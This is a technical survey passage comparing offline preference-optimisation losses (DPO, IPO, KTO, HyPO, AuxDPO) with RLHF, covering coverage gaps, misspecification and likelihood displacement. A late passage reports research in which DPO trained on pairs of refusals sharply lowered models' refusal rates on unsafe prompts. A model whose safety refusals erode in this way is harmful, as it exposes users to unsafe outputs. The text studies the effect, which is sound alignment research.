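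Tang and colleagues give an example where the difference could harm training. The reference policy is a mixture of three bell curves, and the only trainable parameter shifts the whole mixture. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, but the squared penalty also has local minima at large shifts. Gradient descent on it could therefore get stuck at a policy with a high KL divergence.

Tang and colleagues also tracked the squared penalty and the KL divergence while training summarisation models. With a large β, the two rose together. With a small β, the squared penalty grew quickly and was a poor guide to the KL divergence. In the region where they were related, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Both ranges span a factor of 100, although Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as much more variable. For small changes to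 the policy and data from π_ref, the squared penalty should be about twice the KL divergence, but here it was about a tenth of it. This is probably because the policies had moved much further from π_ref on their own responses than on those in the dataset.

The choice of loss mattered mainly when β was large, and the squared losses then kept the KL divergence lowest. When β was small, the policy drifted about equally far under all six losses.

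Because of this mismatch, a policy from partway through offline training may not resemble one from partway through RLHF. The mismatch also breaks the link to the game at every step after the first, because self-play needs the KL gradient computed on the policy's own responses. It does not affect the proof that an offline loss and RLHF share a minimiser, which requires full coverage but does not depend on the path training takes.

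### Responses that the data leave out

Suppose the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, but the dataset compares only A with B, and 80% of raters prefer A. DPO at β = 1 has its minimum wherever A is four times as likely as B. For any c from 0 up to but not including 1, the policy

π(A) = 0.8(1 − c), π(B) = 0.2(1 − c), π(C) = c

has the lowest possible loss. There are infinitely many solutions, and one of them answers C 99.9% of the time.

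IPO and the normalised hinge loss also leave the probability of C undetermined. They only set different odds for A over B, 1.35 to one for IPO and 2.72 to one for the hinge loss. The original SLiC constrains C, because its supervised term raises the probability of a target text and is lowest when unseen responses have zero probability. KTO also differs, because its loss depends on each response's own log-ratio. For a fixed reference point, the KTO loss in this example is lowest when A has all the probability. But if every labelled response to a prompt is undesirable, KTO lowers the probability of those responses without determining where that probability goes.

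Training starts at π_ref, so gradient descent selects one of DPO's solutions. With a separate logit for each response, every step raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. The final probabilities are 0.57 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.29 for C, regardless of C's quality. In a neural network the responses share parameters, so C's final probability depends on how the network relates C's text to A and B.

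Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this problem in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that the data come from π_ref and that the policy's implicit rewards have a mean squared error of at most ε on those data. If π_ref never produces some response, a policy can meet this error bound and still have an RLHF objective of minus infinity.

The proof uses three responses, A, B and C, and π_ref gives probability only to A and B. If the implicit rewards of A and B are both too low by √ε, the difference between them is still correct. But the probabilities of A and B then add up to e^(−√ε/β) instead of 1, and C gets the rest. With an error of 0.01 in each reward and β = 0.1, C gets 9.5% of the probability. Since C has zero probability under π_ref, the KL divergence is infinite.

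A real language model gives every string some probability, so the penalty would be finite. If π_ref gave C a probability of one in a trillion, the KL divergence would be about 2.4, which would lower the objective by only 0.24. The practical damage depends more on how bad C is, and the dataset contains no information about that.

Song and colleagues prove the same result for IPO and conjecture it for other offline losses that compare pairs. They also prove that if no policy can make any response more than C_glo times as likely as π_ref does, DPO's shortfall in the RLHF objective is at most of order C_glo √ε. For free text, however, C_glo is extremely large.

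RLHF needs less coverage from the data. If a developer keeps the reward model's scores between −R and R, the optimal RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from π_ref, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance. The guarantee can still be weak, because with scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response nearly 500 million times as likely as it is under π_ref.

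Song and colleagues proposed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to give DPO a similar restraint. HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the dataset and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model. In the three-response example, a very small KL penalty leaves the odds of A over B at four to one and sets the probability of C at 0.38. The solution is now unique, but it still doesn't depend on how good C is. HyPO's target also differs from RLHF's even with perfect data, because DPO's minimiser already accounts for one KL penalty and HyPO adds another.

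In 2024, HyPO outperformed DPO at summarising Reddit posts. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% against human summaries, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence from the reference policy of 49, compared with 69. It still did worse than full reinforcement learning. On general chat, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%.

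### Coverage and the curvature of the loss

The harm from gaps in the data also depends on the loss. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) places DPO, IPO and SLiC in one framework and compares each trained policy with a benchmark policy that has the best margin for every pair. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, the benchmark is the RLHF optimum. The paper's bound on the KL divergence from the benchmark to the trained policy loosens as coverage gets poorer and tightens as the loss becomes more curved.

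Curvature matters because it keeps the error in the margin small when the excess loss is small. IPO's loss has the same curvature everywhere, but DPO's flattens as the margin grows, so two policies with very different margins can have almost the same DPO loss. SLiC's hinge has no curvature away from its kink, so this argument doesn't establish a comparable advantage for SLiC.

The theorem requires coverage only of the benchmark policy, whereas Song and colleagues require coverage of every possible policy. Its condition therefore looks weaker, but the theorem also assumes that all log-probabilities are bounded, so the benchmark gives every response some probability. An unseen response is then harmless only if the policy class ties its probability to those of responses in the data.

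Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter model. DPO and IPO improved at a similar rate at first, but DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO stayed stable. By the end, the average margin was 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. At those margins, the curvature with respect to the scaled margin was 0.0007 for DPO and 2 for IPO.

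The comparison may have put DPO at a disadvantage. Agarwal and colleagues tried values of β between 0.1 and 1, but Tang and colleagues found that the logistic loss often needs a larger β than the squared loss. The collapse happened when DPO trained for a long time with weak regularisation, and a higher β or earlier stopping might have prevented much of it.

When the dataset covers the possible responses poorly, DPO is no longer guaranteed to match RLHF, because the policy that minimises both objectives is no longer the only minimiser of the DPO loss. DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge loss also don't determine how the policy ranks responses missing from the dataset. Online IPO keeps its link to self-play because the policy generates the responses it trains on.

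### What online training gains

Coverage does not fully explain the advantage of online training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training with the same IPO loss. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters to relabel four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to label fresh samples. Both methods therefore had the same information about the raters.

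On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training, and a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The comparison should have favoured offline training, because it pooled results from many offline configurations but used only one online configuration.

To test coverage, they saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling the pairs keeps the same responses, but the resulting policy did barely better than one trained on the original dataset, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples need to be recent but not perfectly fresh.

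Shuffling changes the learning problem even though the pairs stay the same. In the online run, each pair comes from the current policy. After shuffling, most pairs come from earlier or later policies. The two responses in a pair still come from the same policy snapshot, so they are not the independent draws from the whole collection that the offline IPO proof requires.

Better data did not close the gap either. The researchers sampled new pairs from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and relabelled them. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Tang and colleagues see this as a failure of the theory, which they read as promising an improvement over the policy that generated the data. For IPO, the actual guarantee is

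p(π ≻ μ) ≥ ½ − β [KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The trained policy is guaranteed to beat the data policy only if it is allowed to move as far from π_ref as the data policy does. At β = 0.1, this guarantee is vacuous once the data policy's KL divergence from π_ref exceeds the trained policy's by 5. The theory also assumes that μ covers all responses, but a fully trained policy rarely produces poor ones.

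The offline policies were better at telling good responses from bad. The sign of the log-ratio margin correctly identified the preferred response in the dataset 60% to 70% of the time for offline policies, and about half the time or less for online policies. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and among the offline runs, accuracy on the dataset hardly predicted the win rate. Using larger policies or a loss that does not compare pairs did not close the gap in response quality.

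Offline training did benefit from data that resembled the starting policy's own output. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with DPO on mathematics problems. They took each preferred response either from the model being trained or from the dataset's official solutions, and each rejected response either from the model being trained or from a weaker one, Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, for two sizes of Baichuan2.

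| Preferred response from | Rejected response from | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model itself | Model itself | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Official solution | Model itself | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model itself | Weaker model | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Official solution | Weaker model | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Training on the model's own responses worked best at both model sizes. The effect was much weaker in the larger model, where training on none of its own responses came second. The training was all offline, so matching the data to the starting policy brings some benefit even without new samples during training.

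For IPO, the gap partly reflects the different targets of offline and online training. But the online policy also learned from a separate preference model, which classified new pairs more accurately than the offline policy did. Some of the online policy's advantage may therefore come from that model's greater accuracy, a benefit RLHF also has.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO treats the policy as a reward model, which works only if the policy can represent the raters' reward. A network with a limited set of parameters may not be able to. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds, among the rewards the network can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

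Their example has three responses and one parameter θ. The rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and the policy is

π(A) ∝ e^θ, π(B) ∝ e^(−θ), π(C) ∝ 1,

with a uniform reference policy at θ = 0. Raising A always lowers B, so the policy can't favour both of them over C. Up to a constant, its implicit rewards for A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0.

If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO matches the preference for A over C by setting βθ = 1. The few comparisons that include B have little effect on the fit, so B falls below C although it is the best response. At β = 1 the policy gives A with probability 0.67, B with 0.09 and C with 0.24. The average reward drops from 1 to 0.85, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

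If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, the same loss gives βθ = −0.5 and favours B. When the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of A with C exceed about 65% of the data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would favour B in every case, because it maximises the average reward of the policy's own responses. For large β, RLHF sets βθ to about −0.5.

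The reference policy covers all three responses in this example, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to succeed. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' positive theorem, because the theorem assumes that the implicit rewards are accurate, and no setting of θ makes them accurate here.

IPO and SLiC would fail in the same way, since any loss with f'(0) < 0 raises θ when A keeps beating C. The first step of KTO on the same labels would fail this way too. In this example, the losses still agree with each other but no longer match reward-based training. Fresh samples help here because the uniform starting policy produces all pairs equally often, so the first self-play step favours B.

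With a neural network, online IPO still follows the self-play gradient, but the other game-theoretic results depend on what the network can represent. Self-play may stop at a policy that no small parameter change can improve, even though it is not the equilibrium. The proof that IPO on uniformly sampled pairs is equivalent to mirror descent assumes a separate logit for each response, so it does not apply to a network with shared parameters.

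Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, gives each response y an adjustable number δ(y), which it adds to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. The numbers must satisfy

E[δ(y) ∇ log π_ref(y)] = 0, with y drawn from π_ref.

For large β, adding such a δ to the reward doesn't change the RLHF policy. In the example, the condition means δ(A) = δ(B). The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of the expressible part (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0). AuxDPO can therefore fit the preferences exactly with βθ = −0.5, the same value RLHF gives, whichever pair is most common in the data.

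For a language model, AuxDPO estimates the condition from the dataset and enforces it through a penalty. A dataset of n pairs has 2n values of δ, and the model usually has far more parameters. If the gradients of different responses are linearly independent, the only exact solution is δ = 0, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. Any improvement over DPO must then come from violating the condition slightly, which lets δ account for part of the labels so that the policy fits them less closely.

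A network this large can also fit the margins of most datasets, so the problem may be less severe on the training pairs than in the one-parameter example. The network's limits matter more for how it generalises to other responses.

AuxDPO nevertheless did well in the experiments. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the general UltraFeedback dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. AuxDPO raised accuracy from 25.4% to 39.3%, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 31.7% for IPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO's lead was smaller. It reached 52.0%, compared with 46.6% for DPO and 47.2% for IPO. These comparisons did not include RLHF, so they don't show whether the repair brings DPO closer to it.

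### Preferred responses that become less likely

The log-ratio margin measures only relative change, so training can widen it while the preferred response becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses, which is harmless if they are as good as the preferred response, but they can also mean the opposite of it.

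Displacement cannot happen on a single pair when each response has its own logit. A small step raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the winner's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is never negative. Displacement therefore comes from shared parameters.

A language model computes the logit of a token as the inner product of two vectors, one for the token and one for the context. Suppose the winner and the loser are single tokens with vectors v_w and v_l. A gradient step moves the context vector in the direction v_w − v_l, so the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in that direction. If the winner and the loser are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the winner's meaning.

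For example, suppose a model has three possible answers and training can change only one feature, which measures how negative the context is. This feature has a weight of 1 in the score for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training has to lower this feature, which helps "Yes" the most.

| Log-ratio margin of "No" over "Never" | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
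| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.87 |

DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all move the model down this table and differ only in where they stop. At β = 1, IPO stops at a margin of 0.5 and the normalised hinge loss at 1. DPO does not stop if every label favours "No". Razin and colleagues' theory covers all three losses, but they leave KTO for future work. KTO's first step is the same if the pair is split into two single labels, but its push on "Never" later weakens faster than its push on "No". In this example, with β = 1, equal weights and an exact reference point, KTO settles when "No" has a probability of about 0.47 and "Yes" about 0.51.

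Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten prompts. IPO gave similar results.

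For longer responses, the theory suggests a score for how similar the model's representations of the two responses are. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed context vectors, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The theory treats these vectors as free parameters, though in a real network they are not. The score still correctly ranked groups of training pairs by how far the preferred responses fell in probability, while a count of the differences in wording did not.

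In the most serious case, Razin and colleagues gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained each model with DPO on its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one refusal over another. This reduced Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Sampling the dataset from the reference policy therefore does not prevent displacement.

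### Explanations and remedies

Yan and colleagues explain the falling probabilities differently. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and find that the gradient for the rejected response is π(y_w) / π(y_l) times as large as the gradient for the preferred one. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected response becomes rare. They conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses, and that reward models avoid this problem because their gradients are balanced.

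But training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters. A parameter's effect on a probability is proportional to that probability, which cancels the imbalance. DPO's two gradients with respect to log-probabilities are equal and opposite, just as a reward model's are. Razin and colleagues' account, which relies on shared parameters, is a better explanation.

Displacement can be desirable when neither response in a pair is good, because both should become less likely. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO makes both responses less likely and a better response outside the dataset more likely, because the policy generalises from features that the responses share. Without shared features, DPO can make a poor response more likely instead.

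The most direct remedy is to choose pairs whose responses differ clearly. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates no longer fell. Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses, similar to the one in the original SLiC, also prevented the drop but worked less well.

Yan and colleagues tried a lower β for the rejected response than for the preferred one, so that the loss pushes down the rejected response's probability less strongly. This did better than DPO, IPO and SLiC on their mathematics tests. On poems, with β = 0.1 for the preferred response, lowering the rejected response's β below about 0.08 brought no reliable gain. Like the supervised term, this change takes the loss outside the GPO family, so the proof that the loss shares a minimiser with RLHF no longer applies.

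In 2025 experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, preferred and rejected responses both became less likely under DPO and IPO, but the drop was much smaller under IPO, whose target limits the margin. Gopalan and colleagues point out that their one-parameter example is worse than displacement, because the better response becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely. This happens at the exact minimum of the loss, so stopping training at a better point or using a different optimiser would not remove the cause.

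Displacement can affect all the pairwise losses, since it follows from the direction they share. RLHF protects against it because a comparison of two refusals changes only the reward model, and the policy then learns from scores for whatever it produces. The game offers similar protection. Suppose that in the "No" and "Never" example 80% of raters prefer "No" to "Never" and everyone prefers either to "Yes". The first step of online IPO then makes the context more negative. Both "No" and "Never" become more likely, though the increase in "Never" is a slight drawback, and "Yes" becomes less likely because the fresh pairs include it.
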